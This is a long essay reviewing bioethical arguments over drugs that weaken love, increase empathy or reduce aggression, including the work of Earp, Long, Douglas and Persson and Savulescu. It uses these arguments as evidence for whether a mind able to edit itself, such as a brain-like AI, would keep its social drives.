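# Drugs for love, empathy and aggression, and whether a mind that could edit itself would keep its social drives

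## Social drives, and what it means to edit one

Since 2008 bioethicists have argued about drugs that would change how a person feels about other people, for example by weakening an unwanted love, strengthening empathy or reducing aggression. *If I Could Just Stop Loving You* (Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical case from an internet support group. A woman had left an abusive boyfriend about ten months earlier. She knew he was a terrible person. She had tried to date other men but broke it off each time, wishing she were back with him, and she was scared she would never be in love again. Suppose a doctor had offered her a pill that would end the longing and leave the rest of her as it was. Would she have good reason to take it, and would she have any reason to refuse?

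Someone could make the same offer about sympathy, a bad temper, or the wish to be liked, and could make it to a machine as well as a human. A machine built with drives like ours, and with access to its own workings, could change those drives whenever it saw a reason to. We can't observe whether it would keep the ones that tie it to other people, because no such machine exists. But many people have thought about changes of this kind to themselves or to others, and some have undergone them. Their reasons for accepting or refusing are the best evidence available.

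*The Medicalization of Love* (Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu, 2015) reports an objection from Diana Aurenque and Christopher McDougall, who say that an abused woman first needs the authorities and social services, and that drugging away her feelings is no substitute. That is surely right for someone who still lives with her abuser. The woman on the forum is a clearer example than most because she has already left and now has to deal with the longing.

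### The drives in question

In this report, a social drive is an inborn tendency to be moved by other people. One example is attachment, the lasting bond to a particular person that makes closeness soothing and separation painful. Sympathy and the wish for approval are others. Aggression also counts, because it is mostly a response to other people threatening us, insulting us or getting in our way.

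"Sympathy" covers two things that a drug might affect differently. Affective empathy is feeling some of what another person feels, not just knowing what they feel. Compassion is concern for another's welfare that moves one to help, whether or not one shares the feeling. A nurse who feels ill at the sight of a burned child has affective empathy. Another nurse may share little of the child's distress but have the compassion to work calmly through the night caring for the child. The two often occur together, but someone who feels another's distress too strongly may leave instead of helping.

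Aggression needs a similar division. Reactive aggression is a heated response to a provocation or threat. Planned aggression uses force as a means to some other end and may involve no anger. A drug that calms rage could therefore have little effect on a bully who plans his attacks, or on a general.

### Fisher's three systems

Most of the debate about love drugs borrows a scheme from the anthropologist Helen Fisher. *Defining the Brain Systems of Lust, Romantic Attraction, and Attachment* (Fisher, Aron and colleagues, 2002) proposes that mammals and birds have three distinct but related systems for mating and parenting. Lust makes an animal seek sex with any suitable partner, and the paper ties it mainly to oestrogens and androgens such as testosterone. Attraction narrows the search to one partner. In people it brings exhilaration, sleeplessness and constant thoughts of the beloved, and the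 paper links it to high dopamine and norepinephrine and low serotonin. Attachment keeps a couple together long enough to raise their young. It feels calm and secure, and the paper links it to oxytocin and vasopressin.

They argued that the systems can run separately. Middle-aged men and women who took testosterone had more sexual thoughts and more sex, but did not report feeling more passion for their partners or more attachment to them. If that holds generally, someone editing love could turn down attachment to an ex without changing desire. Earp and colleagues use the scheme to sort the possible drugs, though they call the choice fairly arbitrary and warn that the chemistry overlaps. For instance, oxytocin can alter activity in dopamine pathways, so a drug aimed at one system may well disturb another.

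The evidence for the scheme's chemical assignments is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Toward a new theory of couple functioning*, a 2025 review, repeats the phases and their hormones without qualification. For attraction, Fisher's group listed 13 features of being in love and found that five resembled known effects of brain chemicals. They argued for low serotonin because lovers think obsessively about the beloved and the standard drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder act on serotonin. In *Refuting Six Misconceptions about Romantic Love*, Langeslag (2024) cites a study in which women in love had higher blood serotonin than women who were not, though this doesn't settle the matter, because serotonin in the blood is not serotonin in the brain. She knows of only one study that measured dopamine release while people looked at pictures of their beloved, and it found the release in parts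 of the frontal cortex, not in the regions where researchers would have expected it. She thinks love has many components, each with its own network and mix of chemicals.

In *Romantic love evolved by co-opting mother-infant bonding*, Bode (2023) rejects Fisher's division. He thinks her "attraction" combines two systems. One picks out a mate. The other makes people crave being near someone they have bonded with or are bonding with, and feel distress when that person is away. In his theory, much of this second system evolved from the bond between mother and infant. If he is right, a drug that dulled the woman's longing for her ex might also affect her feelings for a child, which would make it a much worse option than it seems under Fisher's scheme.

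In *The Evidence for the Pharmaceutical Strengthening of Attachment*, the philosopher Herissone-Kelly (2022) objects to calling attachment a drive. He points out that a hungry person wants food in general and stops wanting it after a meal, whereas attachment is to a particular person and isn't used up by an evening together. He concludes that attachment is a settled disposition to think, feel and behave in certain ways towards that person. The definition of a social drive given above is loose enough to include such a disposition. The distinction still matters, as he argues, because some of the experiments that seem to show a drug strengthening attachment may show only that it strengthens the feelings that go with attachment. Likewise, a pill meant to weaken attachment might take away the woman's ache and leave her just as likely to go back.

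### How edits differ

An edit is a deliberate, direct change to the strength or target of a drive. Persuasion and practice don't count because they are indirect. If a friend talks the woman out of her longing, the change happens through her own thinking, and she can argue back, which she can't do with a pill.

Most edits that bioethicists discuss weaken or strengthen a drive. An edit could also retarget a drive, changing its object but not its strength. Langeslag's example of a married person with a crush on someone else comes close to this, since that person might want to love the crush less and the spouse more.

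An edit's scope probably matters more than its direction. A selective edit changes a drive only towards one person or in one kind of situation, while a general edit changes it towards everyone and in every situation. The woman wants a selective edit, but existing drugs mostly make general ones. Those that lower testosterone, for example, usually reduce sexual desire overall. Langeslag expects that a drug targeting love for one specific person would be hard to design. Selective changes do occur without drugs, however. People who live closely together in their first years usually feel no sexual interest in each other later (the Westermarck effect). In Capgras's delusion, a patient recognises his wife's face, apparently without the usual feeling of familiarity, and concludes that she is an impostor. Earp and colleagues suggest that both phenomena could guide the development of future drugs,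 ideally without the delusion, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

A drug's edit may be hard to reverse, because a person will stop taking the drug only if she still sees a reason to stop, and the edit may have removed that reason. Long (2025), in *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, treats the anti-love drug (a drug or other biological treatment meant to weaken lust, attraction or attachment) as a precommitment, which is a constraint that people put on their own later choices. Ulysses, tied to the mast, still wants to go to the Sirens. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram will feel ill if he drinks, but he still craves alcohol. The anti-love drug would keep the wish to return from forming at all. Long thinks this is acceptable where it protects a considered decision to leave. He also imagines a man who breaks off a good relationship in anger over a forgivable wrong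 and takes the pill on impulse. The drug would prevent the second thoughts that might have led him to go back.

People may choose an edit or have one forced on them, and many cases fall between the two. Some American sex offenders can get parole on condition that they take drugs to suppress testosterone. The newspaper *Haaretz*, which Earp and colleagues cite, reported that ultra-Orthodox students in Israel were getting psychiatric drugs to suppress their sexual feelings, at the request of rabbis and marriage counsellors. A student in that position may well have agreed, but it is harder to tell how freely he did so.

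### From Ovid to 2008

The wish for a cure for love is old. Long recounts that the Roman poet Ovid told unhappy lovers to keep busy, dwell on the wrongs the beloved had done them and find someone else to sleep with. None of this is an edit in the strict sense, but some of it partly works. Langeslag reports that after a break-up, thinking badly of the ex reduced people's love but made them feel worse, while distraction improved their mood without reducing their love. Other early remedies treated the body directly, with bloodletting, plenty of water and a diet without rich food or wine. There is no reason to believe that these helped, but modern writers took up the idea behind them, that love is partly a bodily state which a doctor might treat.

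For aggression, the best-known forerunner is Kenneth Clark, the psychologist whose work on black children's self-image the US Supreme Court cited when it ruled against school segregation. In September 1971, at the end of his term as president of the American Psychological Association, he gave an address called "The Pathos of Power". He proposed requiring all powerful leaders, and anyone who hoped to become one, to accept the first perfected biochemical treatment that would "reduce or block the possibility of their using power destructively" (quoted in his oral history, Columbia University 2006). His reason was the threat of nuclear war, and he thought ordinary ways of making people more humane were too slow for the species to rely on. He received press clippings from all over the world and estimated that 90 percent of them were negative.

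Time's *A Pill for Peace?* raised objections that still largely hold. Those who most needed the drug would refuse it if it were voluntary, and whoever dispensed it would rule if it were compulsory. The magazine also doubted that anyone could separate the drive that makes a leader from the drive that makes an aggressor, and it quoted the Stanford psychologist Karl Pribram as saying that wars are generally the work of rational people, not enraged ones. This is the same distinction between reactive and planned aggression, and it counts heavily against any drug that works by calming people. Clark came to much the same conclusion about voluntary use. In a later session of the Columbia University interviews, he called his proposal impractical because the decision makers would have to adopt it themselves and did not see themselves as he saw them. This is an early instance of what is now called the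 bootstrapping problem, in which the people who most lack a moral motive are the least motivated to acquire one.

In one of the stranger replies to Clark, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1971) wrote that he had once asked himself what the ideal biological weapon would be, and had settled on a virus that turned the enemy into pacifists. Any nation would fight such an attack to the death. He concluded, "paradoxically" in his word, that a useful drug should abolish altruism and leave people with an enlightened self-interest, because appeals to altruism cause most of the mischief in the world. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he also congratulated Clark on "a wonderful metaphor". But his letter shows that people were questioning which drives needed editing as early as 1971.

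The modern debates about love drugs and moral enhancement both began in 2008. In *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage*, Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg argued for using biochemistry to help couples keep a good relationship that might otherwise fail. The following year, the neurobiologist Larry Young suggested in *Nature* that drugs to diminish love might also be coming, and the case for anti-love drugs developed from that suggestion. Also in 2008, Thomas Douglas's *Moral Enhancement* defended using biomedical means to reduce emotions that get in the way of acting well, such as violent impulses. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, Ingmar Persson and Savulescu argued that science was giving small groups the power to do enormous harm and that improving people's moral character had become urgent, a concern close to Clark's. Moral bioenhancement, the use of biological means to improve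 a person's moral motives or conduct, has been a standing topic in bioethics ever since.

### Why the debate can serve as a precedent

A self-editing mind is a person or machine that can edit its own drives. Like the people in these cases, it must judge an edit using the drives it has beforehand. The woman on the forum would weigh the pill while still in love, and Clark's leaders would weigh theirs while still attached to power. An AI with human-like social drives would also start from whatever it already cared about. One example is a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns and chooses by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain. So the reasons people give are at least examples of how such a mind can deliberate, even if a machine might weigh them differently.

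These drugs are a limited precedent, mainly because most of them do not exist in the form people imagine. Long assumes a single drug that removes love for one specific person. Earp and colleagues do not assume that anyone will ever invent one pill for falling out of love. Langeslag says researchers would first have to prove that altering the level of some brain chemical changes how strongly a person loves, and they are far from doing so.

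People may judge a real drug differently from an imaginary one. In an earlier survey, people rated a "100% reliable" pill for bringing about love as less acceptable than psychological therapy with the same aim. *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy* (Buyukbabani, Earp and colleagues, 2024) partly repeated that survey with scenarios closer to actual proposals, such as couples therapy assisted by the drug MDMA. People found these much more acceptable and thought the resulting love more authentic.

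## The argument over drugs that weaken love

The case for anti-love drugs is that some love does harm. In their 2013 paper, Earp and colleagues list several examples: love for a violent partner, love for someone other than one's spouse, unrequited love that leads to despair, spurned love that turns violent, an adult's attraction to a child, and devotion to a cult leader. They argue that a person could rightly take a drug against some of these, and that withholding it would sometimes be inhumane. But they want its use to be voluntary, and some people with these attachments don't want a cure.

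### The cases and the four conditions

Their main example is Bonnie, a Canadian newlywed whose story they take from a magazine article. Her husband, Rob, hit her in the face and broke one of her fingers. A few hours later he wept and apologised, and she loved him so much that she believed him when he said it wouldn't happen again. He then abused her constantly for two months. Part of her wanted to leave, but he would cry and become romantic, and she would fall in love with him again.

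Earp and colleagues think Bonnie knows she needs to go. In their terms she has a higher-order desire to leave, meaning one she endorses when she reflects on what she wants, and a lower-order bond to Rob that gets in its way. They set out four conditions that together make the strongest case for a drug:

1. The love is clearly harmful and has to end one way or another.
2. The person would want the drug, so nobody has to override her consent.
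3. The drug would help her follow her higher-order goals instead of her lower-order feelings.
4. She may be psychologically unable to overcome the love without it, which in practice means that she has already tried the ordinary ways.

The reason for removing the love differs from case to case. Bonnie's love stops her acting on her own judgement. The woman on the internet forum has already acted on hers, but her love is now hindering her next relationship. For the adult drawn to a child, the main reason is the danger to someone else, though he may hate the attraction too. A married man falling for another woman against his will wants to keep his marriage. Someone hopelessly in love with a person who will never love her back has only her own despair as a reason, and Earp and colleagues think that can be enough. They also mention jealous murder but never work that case through. It is harder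 than it looks, because a drug that calmed the jealous man's rage might protect people just as well without removing his love.

The cult follower fails the second condition. He may be content, and mostly his friends and family see the harm. Earp and colleagues compare him to abused partners who show something like Stockholm syndrome, named after hostages in a 1973 Swedish bank robbery who defended their captors. A woman in this position may see the violence as justified or even meaningful, so someone else would have to force the drug on her. They consider whether love itself might impair her judgement enough to permit this, and cite a study in which people newly in love resembled patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder on one measure of serotonin function. It would be dangerous to rely on that argument, since it would make everyone who has just fallen in love a candidate for treatment.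 They ask instead for very strong evidence that she can't decide for herself and is at risk of serious harm. Even then they seem unsure, because in one passage they would limit outsiders to ordinary methods in such cases, but in their conclusion they allow that "intervention" might be justified.

Some critics doubt that these drugs would act on love at all. In *Controlling Love*, Herissone-Kelly cites Andrew McGee's point that whatever a drug takes away from a paedophile, it isn't anything we would want to call love. He notes that one could also question whether a woman who depends emotionally on her abuser really loves him. Earp and colleagues answer that the label makes no difference to the ethics, and that what matters is whether the feelings do harm and how best to temper them. That seems right, but the label does matter to anyone who wants to know whether people would give up love, because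 a man who gladly loses his attraction to children has not shown that he would give up love.

### Pain, consent and the abuser

The fourth condition can be criticized as too lenient or too strict. People who are wary of drugs say that even terrible suffering can teach unforeseeable lessons, so someone who cuts it short may never know what she missed. Earp and colleagues agree that a person should first try things like keeping her distance, deleting the emails and dwelling on the loved one's faults, which are safer and leave more room to deal with whatever caused the problem. But they also ask whether the condition is too strict for a man who could get over a harmful love unaided, but only through long and severe misery that seems pointless to him. They say philosophers will disagree about whether he may take the pill, and they decline to say how much pain is enough. They do expect that Bonnie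 would have been justified in taking it long before Rob began banging her head against the living-room floor.

Pain after a break-up can help someone see that leaving was a mistake, or work out what to look for in the next partner. But the woman on the forum already knows what her ex is like, and after ten months there is little sign that she is learning anything else from the pain.

Consent is a bigger problem than the four conditions make it seem. Earp and colleagues deal mainly with people who refuse the drug, and argue that we should be slow to assume we know better than someone else what is good for her. That protects the contented cult follower from his relatives, but it doesn't help a doctor judge a hesitant yes. Bonnie might ask for the pill the morning after a beating and refuse it that evening, once Rob has cried. Love affects her decision about the drug as much as her decision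 to stay. Fear of Rob might affect it too, or pressure from a mother who never liked him. In a footnote, the 2013 paper leaves informed consent aside as a problem that any new drug raises, but few drugs act on the very feeling that is swaying the patient's decision.

Aurenque and McDougall, discussing a woman still living with her attacker, objected that the drug treats the victim and leaves the abuser alone. In their 2015 article on medicalization, Earp and colleagues add a story from the writer Jonah Lehrer. A psychiatrist asks a patient how her antidepressants are working. She says she feels much better, but she is still married to the same alcoholic, and now he's tolerable. An anti-love drug should make such a husband harder to tolerate, so the story counts against drugs that help people bear a bad marriage more than against drugs that help them leave one. But the objection still applies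 in another form, because Rob would still be free to hit the next woman.

Earp and colleagues accept that medicine should add to social remedies and never replace them. They quote Kristina Gupta, a gender theorist, who wants scholars to ask how treatments for individuals could work alongside wider social change. They also cite an author named Purdy, who thinks political action would protect women's health far better than medicine, but adds that even in the best circumstances a few women would need all the help medicine could give. This is a good principle, but a government that had a pill might well skimp on refuges and prosecutions, because the pill is likely to cost less.

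### Love as a medical problem

Even if a drug helped Bonnie, it might change how everyone else thinks about heartbreak. The sociologist John Evans wrote that many people don't want medicine to cover more and more of human experience, and that "we can all fear the medicalization of love". Earp and colleagues take the fear seriously. Psychiatrists regarded same-sex attraction as a disorder until the 1970s. Drug companies could invent conditions such as "adultery proneness syndrome" and then sell drugs to treat them. Gupta has warned that people in non-monogamous relationships might turn to drugs to fit in with a society that disapproves of them.

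Earp and colleagues reply that none of this is inevitable. Patients' groups can fight a diagnosis, as campaigners successfully did with homosexuality, and Gupta has proposed restricting what drug companies may do and changing what medical students learn. Earp and colleagues would also let doctors prescribe a drug because it would improve a person's life, without first diagnosing a disease. The heartbroken would then not have to be labelled ill, but the need for a diagnosis also limits what doctors can treat. Without that limit, doctors would have to rely on some view of what makes a life better. They can be very confident in such a view and still be wrong, as those who tried to cure homosexuality were.

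Michael Hauskeller argued in *Clipping the Angel's Wings* (2015) that the fear is justified. His argument, which Earp and colleagues quote at length in their response to critics, is a dilemma. If research on drugs for love succeeds, some people will be able to control others by controlling whom they love. If the drugs give only a gentle push, we might as well stick to counselling, wine and chocolate. He thinks a research programme that had to avoid being too successful would be very odd.

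They offer three replies. First, they would place couples therapy with MDMA in a middle ground between chocolate and mind control. Second, they think the potential abuse of brain electrodes, which surgeons already implant to treat Parkinson's disease, calls for strict rules and harsh penalties, not a ban. Third, common drugs such as antidepressants and the contraceptive pill probably affect people's relationships already, so it would be better to study the effects than to ignore them.

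These answers are decent when the drug is meant to help a couple stay together, but weaker for anti-love drugs. The fourth condition calls for a drug that works where willpower and ordinary methods have failed, which is more than a gentle push. A drug strong enough to free Bonnie from Rob would also be strong enough for her family to use to end her love for a later boyfriend they disliked. Regulation might keep the drug from them, but that would depend on how good the regulation is.

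Herissone-Kelly thinks the kind of control should worry us more than the degree. He objects to a love potion because it would create a relationship that wasn't founded on genuine reasons. He sets anti-love drugs aside, but his point seems to favour them in a case like Bonnie's. She has every reason to stop loving Rob, but her feelings don't respond to those reasons.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm raises a different objection, that people value love for its own sake, so anyone who treats it as a means to health or happiness has mistaken the kind of good it is. Earp and colleagues reply that many societies have seen love differently. The ancient Greeks and medieval Europeans, for instance, thought lovesickness was a type of insanity. But as Earp and colleagues acknowledge in a note, Nyholm claims only to describe the values people have now, so the history doesn't refute him. If he is right, giving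 up a love is a loss in itself, even for someone who is much better off afterwards, but that doesn't mean nobody should do it.

### The same drugs and same-sex attraction

The argument leads to its most uncomfortable result when the love harms nobody. In 2013, Earp and colleagues called any attempt to repress same-sex attraction seriously misguided, and said nobody must ever be allowed to inflict this on a child. But they also imagined a competent adult who believes his same-sex attractions are damaging his relationship with God. They would feel free to try to talk him out of treatment, but would defer to him if he still wanted it after careful thought.

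*Sexual identity or religious freedom* describes how discredited practices for changing people's orientation, including exorcism, electric shocks and hormones, persist in more than 60 countries although many jurisdictions have banned them. Strizzi and Di Nucci (2023), in *Reply to Sullins (2023) on the Ethical and Human Rights Concerns*, list antipsychotics, antidepressants and hormone injections among the methods. Vierra and Earp (2015), in *Born this way?*, supported President Obama's call for a national ban on psychotherapy meant to change orientation or gender identity. His administration opposed the therapy because it harms minors psychologically.

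In *Brave New Love*, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2014) worried that research into the biology of sexual orientation might one day make "high-tech" conversion therapy work. They called for legal safeguards to protect children from it, but argued that it might be permissible for adults who ask for it, in rare cases and under strict conditions. Their central case was a yeshiva student whose attraction to men gets in the way of his spiritual goals. They thought concern for his welfare might justify helping him, even if his suffering came from homophobic norms he had absorbed.

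Delmas (2014), in *Three Harms of "Conversion" Therapy*, accepts that the student might benefit, but argues that nobody should create the therapy, because in a society that favours heterosexuality the mere option would harm gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Relatives and clergy who now accept that orientation is outside a person's control might start pressing him to change it. He would also have to justify staying as he was. She quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote that once I know I have a choice, "my failure to choose now counts against me". Converting could also become rational for each person, while every conversion left those who refused more isolated.

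This is a strong argument, and it holds even if the student's decision is entirely free. Part of it also applies to Bonnie. If a pill against love were on sale, people might blame a woman who stayed with a violent husband for not taking it. But nothing justifies Rob's violence, so pressuring her to leave him wrongs her less than pressuring a gay man to become straight wrongs him.

It also matters whether a drug affects love for one person or attraction to a whole class of people. A pill that removed only Bonnie's love for Rob would be of limited use for conversion, since a gay man who took it to stop loving one boyfriend could fall in love with another man. A pill for the adult drawn to children would have to remove his attraction to a whole class. His case has nothing morally in common with the student's, but the technique that helped him might be close to the one Delmas doesn't want anyone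 to develop. So someone could support research into drugs that target love for one person and still oppose research into drugs that act on whole classes, although Earp and colleagues don't draw the line there.

### Whose reason is it?

One way to tell whether the student's reason for wanting the drug is his own is to look at where the harm comes from, as Earp and colleagues do. They think that in same-sex love, or love between castes in India, the harm comes from other people's norms and not from the love. This suggests a test, which is to imagine that the disapproval is gone. Bonnie would still have a broken finger, but two lovers from different castes would have no harm left to treat.

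The test is less helpful with the student. If his rabbis changed their minds and he felt relieved, then he had been responding to their pressure. But he might still believe that God forbids what he feels. By this test the reason would then be his own, even though he learned the belief from the same rabbis. It would be unfair to reject the reason just because he was taught it, since everyone learns their values from somebody, including the secular reader who finds his belief absurd.

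Another approach is to look at how he reached the decision. The clinical psychologist Douglas Haldeman, whom Earp and colleagues quote, says that a person should first try to resolve the anti-gay stigma he has absorbed from his family, school and community. The case is hard only if he has examined all this and still feels committed to changing. Haldeman's approach at least gives a person a chance to notice the pressure, but it requires a place to think that is reasonably free of that pressure, which a student whose rabbi has arranged the prescription doesn't have.

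Such pressure is also common. *Sexual orientation and gender identity and expression conversion exposure and their correlates*, a study from Québec, cites an American survey of people aged 13 to 24 in which two thirds said that someone had tried to convince them to change their orientation or gender identity. A doctor who got such a request from a young adult would have good reason to suspect that someone else had influenced it.

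The answer matters less to Earp and colleagues than one would expect. They say a drug might be permissible for someone who suffers badly enough over a love between castes, even when unjust pressure is the only cause of the suffering, as long as the person asks for it. By the same rule, a gay woman who is happy with her sexuality and unexpectedly falls for a man would be just as entitled to a drug against that love. This position is humane and consistent, but we learn little from a request like the student's about which drives a person would change if left alone. The woman on the forum is a better guide, because she would still have her reason if everyone around her stopped caring whom she loved.

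### Long's argument from weakness of will

Many people first object that a love pill would make a person inauthentic. The President's Council on Bioethics, writing about drugs that blunt memories, warned of "falsifying our perception of the world and undermining our true identity". In the 2015 article, Earp and colleagues give several answers. Sex, massage and couples therapy also change the chemistry of attachment, and nobody thinks they make a couple's love fake. A drug might help someone live by her own values. And other things can matter more than authenticity, since a man may be perfectly authentic when he is cold and sullen with his wife. But the comparison with massage supports drugs that strengthen love better than it supports drugs that weaken it.

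In a reply specific to anti-love drugs, Long describes the desire to go back to an ex as *akrasia*, the Greek word for weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Someone who switches from one pizza to another has only changed his mind, whereas a diner who resolved to eat a salad but orders a burger at the last minute is akratic, because he made the resolution in order to resist that temptation.

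Long explains the conflict with an account of smokers who relapse. A smoker has a reason to smoke because he'll enjoy it. He also has a more comprehensive reason not to, which takes into account that enjoyment and everything else he knows. If he smokes, he acts on the less comprehensive reason. Similarly, a woman who has left her partner may long for him and still judge, even taking that longing into account, that she is better off without him. Taking the drug is a precommitment that helps keep her from later acting against this judgement.

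Dan Brock calls precommitment a "tyranny of the present" because it stops a future self from revising her plans. Long replies that weakness of will also stops people from running their own lives, and that nearly every choice closes off others. A man too cowardly to ask someone out, for instance, may permanently lose the chance to marry that person. This second point does not fully answer Brock, because the man can still wish he had asked, whereas the drug is meant to stop the wish from forming.

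John Stuart Mill's objection is that people shouldn't bind themselves irrevocably before they have the experience that would inform the choice. A woman who leaves her partner only learns later how badly she misses them. Long answers that knowing more doesn't always make people decide better, because they give too much weight to recent events, and fresh loneliness can crowd out older memories of why they left. That is plausible, but the same bias can distort the decision to leave, as Long says of a man he calls Brett, who takes the pill in anger over a forgivable wrong.

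On authenticity, Long replies that the longing and the resolution both belong to the person, so the drug only strengthens one of her own preferences against another. This answers the fear that a pill would put a stranger's wishes in her head. But if the longing is also hers, the drug takes away something of hers, and Long needs a further reason to side with the resolution. His reason is that the resolution ranks higher because she endorses it on reflection. His argument therefore depends mostly on that ranking, and the fact that both preferences are hers does little to support it.

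Brett's decision to leave was as much his own as anyone's. If he later feels no wish to return, that fits with what he wanted when he took the pill, so it would be genuine under Long's account of authenticity. Yet Long thinks Brett has misused the drug, because on candid reflection he would have judged it better to stay. A person's resolution may also come from outside pressure. Long suggests that some people may choose covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve, because they don't want to imply that their commitment is less than absolute. The yeshiva student faces a stronger form of that pressure. A woman who leaves a man because her parents can't bear his caste may also be resolute.

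Long admits that outsiders can hardly tell which of a person's preferences ranks higher, and that the person's own account is unreliable, so he wants to limit who can get the drug. One option is to require a doctor's prescription, as with the drugs for alcohol dependence. Another is Emma Gordon's idea of an "enhancement counselor", who would question people about whether the change fits values they would endorse on reflection. He calls the first imperfect and the second speculative. A compulsory waiting period might help Brett more than either, since his judgement would probably recover once he had calmed down. Time also helps show which preference ranks higher. The woman on the forum has kept to her decision for months despite her longing, which is better evidence of what she wants on reflection than anything a doctor could learn in an hour.

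### Whether anyone proposes ending love itself

None of these defenders proposes removing the capacity to love. Long imagines a selective drug. Earp and colleagues' first condition refers to "the love in question", and each of their cases involves a particular person or, with paedophilia, a class of people. They see the general effect of testosterone-lowering drugs as a drawback, and they prefer the outcome in two patients, described in a note, who reported losing a harmful sexual interest but keeping their interest in adults. For the woman on the forum, a drug that ended all love would bring about what she fears.

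They come closest to describing a general edit when they discuss antidepressants. They cite a study in which 80 percent of patients said they had become less able to cry, worry, get angry or care about other people's feelings. They say that for someone trying to detach from a partner, such blunting "might be at least partially the point". But they present it as a crude way to achieve a narrower aim, and hope for more precise drugs.

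But their principles would not rule out an edit that removed all of a person's attachments. Suppose a hermit came to believe that every human attachment kept him from God, and asked for a drug to end them all. He would consent to the drug, and it would serve his higher-order goals. He would also call the attachments harmful, and in the same-sex case Earp and colleagues were prepared to defer to a man whose idea of harm rested on beliefs they considered absurd. They could try to persuade the hermit to keep his attachments, but it is hard to see why they could refuse him the drug.

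## The argument over drugs that strengthen empathy or reduce aggression

A woman who takes an anti-love drug does so mainly for her own sake, whereas a drug that made people kinder or less violent would mostly benefit others and might even leave the person who took it worse off. That makes such a drug easier to defend morally, but it is less clear why anyone would want to take it.

### Douglas and the emotions that get in the way

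Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, argued against the view that healthy people must never use biomedical means to improve themselves. Opponents often say that enhancement would harm others. For example, someone who took a drug to become more intelligent might beat others to good jobs. Douglas chose better motives as an enhancement that avoids this objection, because other people usually benefit when someone's motives improve.

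Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, with some favouring correct moral reasoning and others favouring emotions such as sympathy. Douglas tried to avoid this dispute by looking for emotions that are bad motives on any plausible view, or that interfere with all the good ones. He called these counter-moral emotions. One example is a strong aversion to a racial group, which can bias someone trying to weigh two people's claims fairly and limit his sympathy for members of that group. Another is an impulse to violence, which can keep a person from reasoning well or feeling for his victim. Douglas accepts that aggression is sometimes needed, as when a bystander sees one person attack another in the street. So he claims only that weakening a counter-moral emotion would improve some people's motives in some circumstances.

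Douglas then imagines a man called Smith, who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill. The pill would improve his motives by weakening an emotion, and it has no side effects. Smith chooses freely and, if he takes the pill, does so for the best possible reasons. Douglas thinks it would probably be permissible for Smith to take it.

The assumption about Smith's reasons matters most here, because it determines which of his motives he uses to judge the pill. Douglas suggests that Smith might believe he ought to take it, want to act morally in future, or care about the public good. None of these is the emotion that the pill would weaken. If Smith dislikes a racial group, his conscience also condemns that dislike, and he follows his conscience. A man who thought the same dislike was justified would see nothing to correct and wouldn't take the pill. The example therefore explains why people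 might remove a drive that their other motives oppose, but it doesn't show that they would remove a drive they approve of or add one they don't miss.

Douglas also considers the philosopher Michael Sandel's objection that people who enhance themselves are too eager to change and too unwilling to accept "the given". He replies that Smith surely shouldn't accept his bad motives. He similarly argues that even if the aversion is central to how Smith sees himself, Smith has reason to preserve it only if it has some value. By that standard, a person would have much more reason to preserve love or sympathy than racial hatred.

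Douglas's answer about freedom is less secure. One objection is that the pill takes away Smith's freedom to act on bad motives. Douglas replies that this makes sense only if we divide a person into a true self and a "brute self" that can constrain it. The mostly subconscious mechanisms behind racial aversion would then belong to the brute self, so weakening them would leave Smith freer. But much of our sympathy also arises subconsciously, so a man who identified with cool calculation could assign his sympathy to the brute self and feel freer without it. Douglas could rightly say that sympathy is a good motive and racial aversion a bad one, but his argument would then depend on that moral judgement, and dividing the self would add little to it.

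### Persson and Savulescu's case for urgency

Douglas claims only that a person may take such a pill. Persson and Savulescu think humanity urgently needs one. The philosopher Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the summary of their 2008 argument, which has five claims:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons.
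3. In a population as large as ours, some people are bound to want to do this unless moral enhancement is widespread.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and drugs that sharpen our thinking would add to the danger, until effective moral enhancement exists.

These claims rest on a theory about evolution. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), a reply to Harris, says that for nearly all of human history people lived in societies small enough for everybody to know each other, with technology that affected only their surroundings. It takes the core moral dispositions to be altruism and a sense of justice. It defines altruism as vividly imagining what it is like to be someone else and wanting that person to feel good and not suffer. According to the paper, these dispositions evolved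 but work mainly within a person's own group. In *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015), which discusses what follows from this today, Savulescu says that we care mostly about family, friends and a community of about 150 people, and that we can empathise with single individuals but not with large numbers.

Harris objects most strongly to the first claim. Persson and Savulescu had pointed to the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save that many so quickly. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who stopped a man from setting off a bomb on a flight with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer needs a threat to avert, and such threats are rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have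 the chance to save as many. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card.

Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument in this exchange, but they give it more space than it deserves. If one person could cause what they call Ultimate Harm, the end of all worthwhile life on Earth, that would be reason enough to worry, however easy it was to save lives.

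The argument depends more on the third claim, which also makes their remedy look inadequate. If one malevolent person is enough, moral enhancement has to reach practically everyone and hardly ever fail. Suppose 10,000 people would use such a weapon if they had it. A drug that changed the minds of 99 in every 100 would be remarkably effective, but 100 people would still be willing to use the weapon. Harris also points out that Persson and Savulescu want to eliminate the risk with an enhancement that they expect only to reduce malevolence. And engineering a virus is planned aggression, which a calming drug might not reduce.

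Their case is stronger for climate change and global poverty, where the harm comes from what millions of fairly decent people do or fail to do. Even a modest improvement in the average person would help. But unlike the change that would stop a terrorist, this one would have to extend people's compassion to strangers and future generations, and a drug that reduced malice or anger wouldn't do that.

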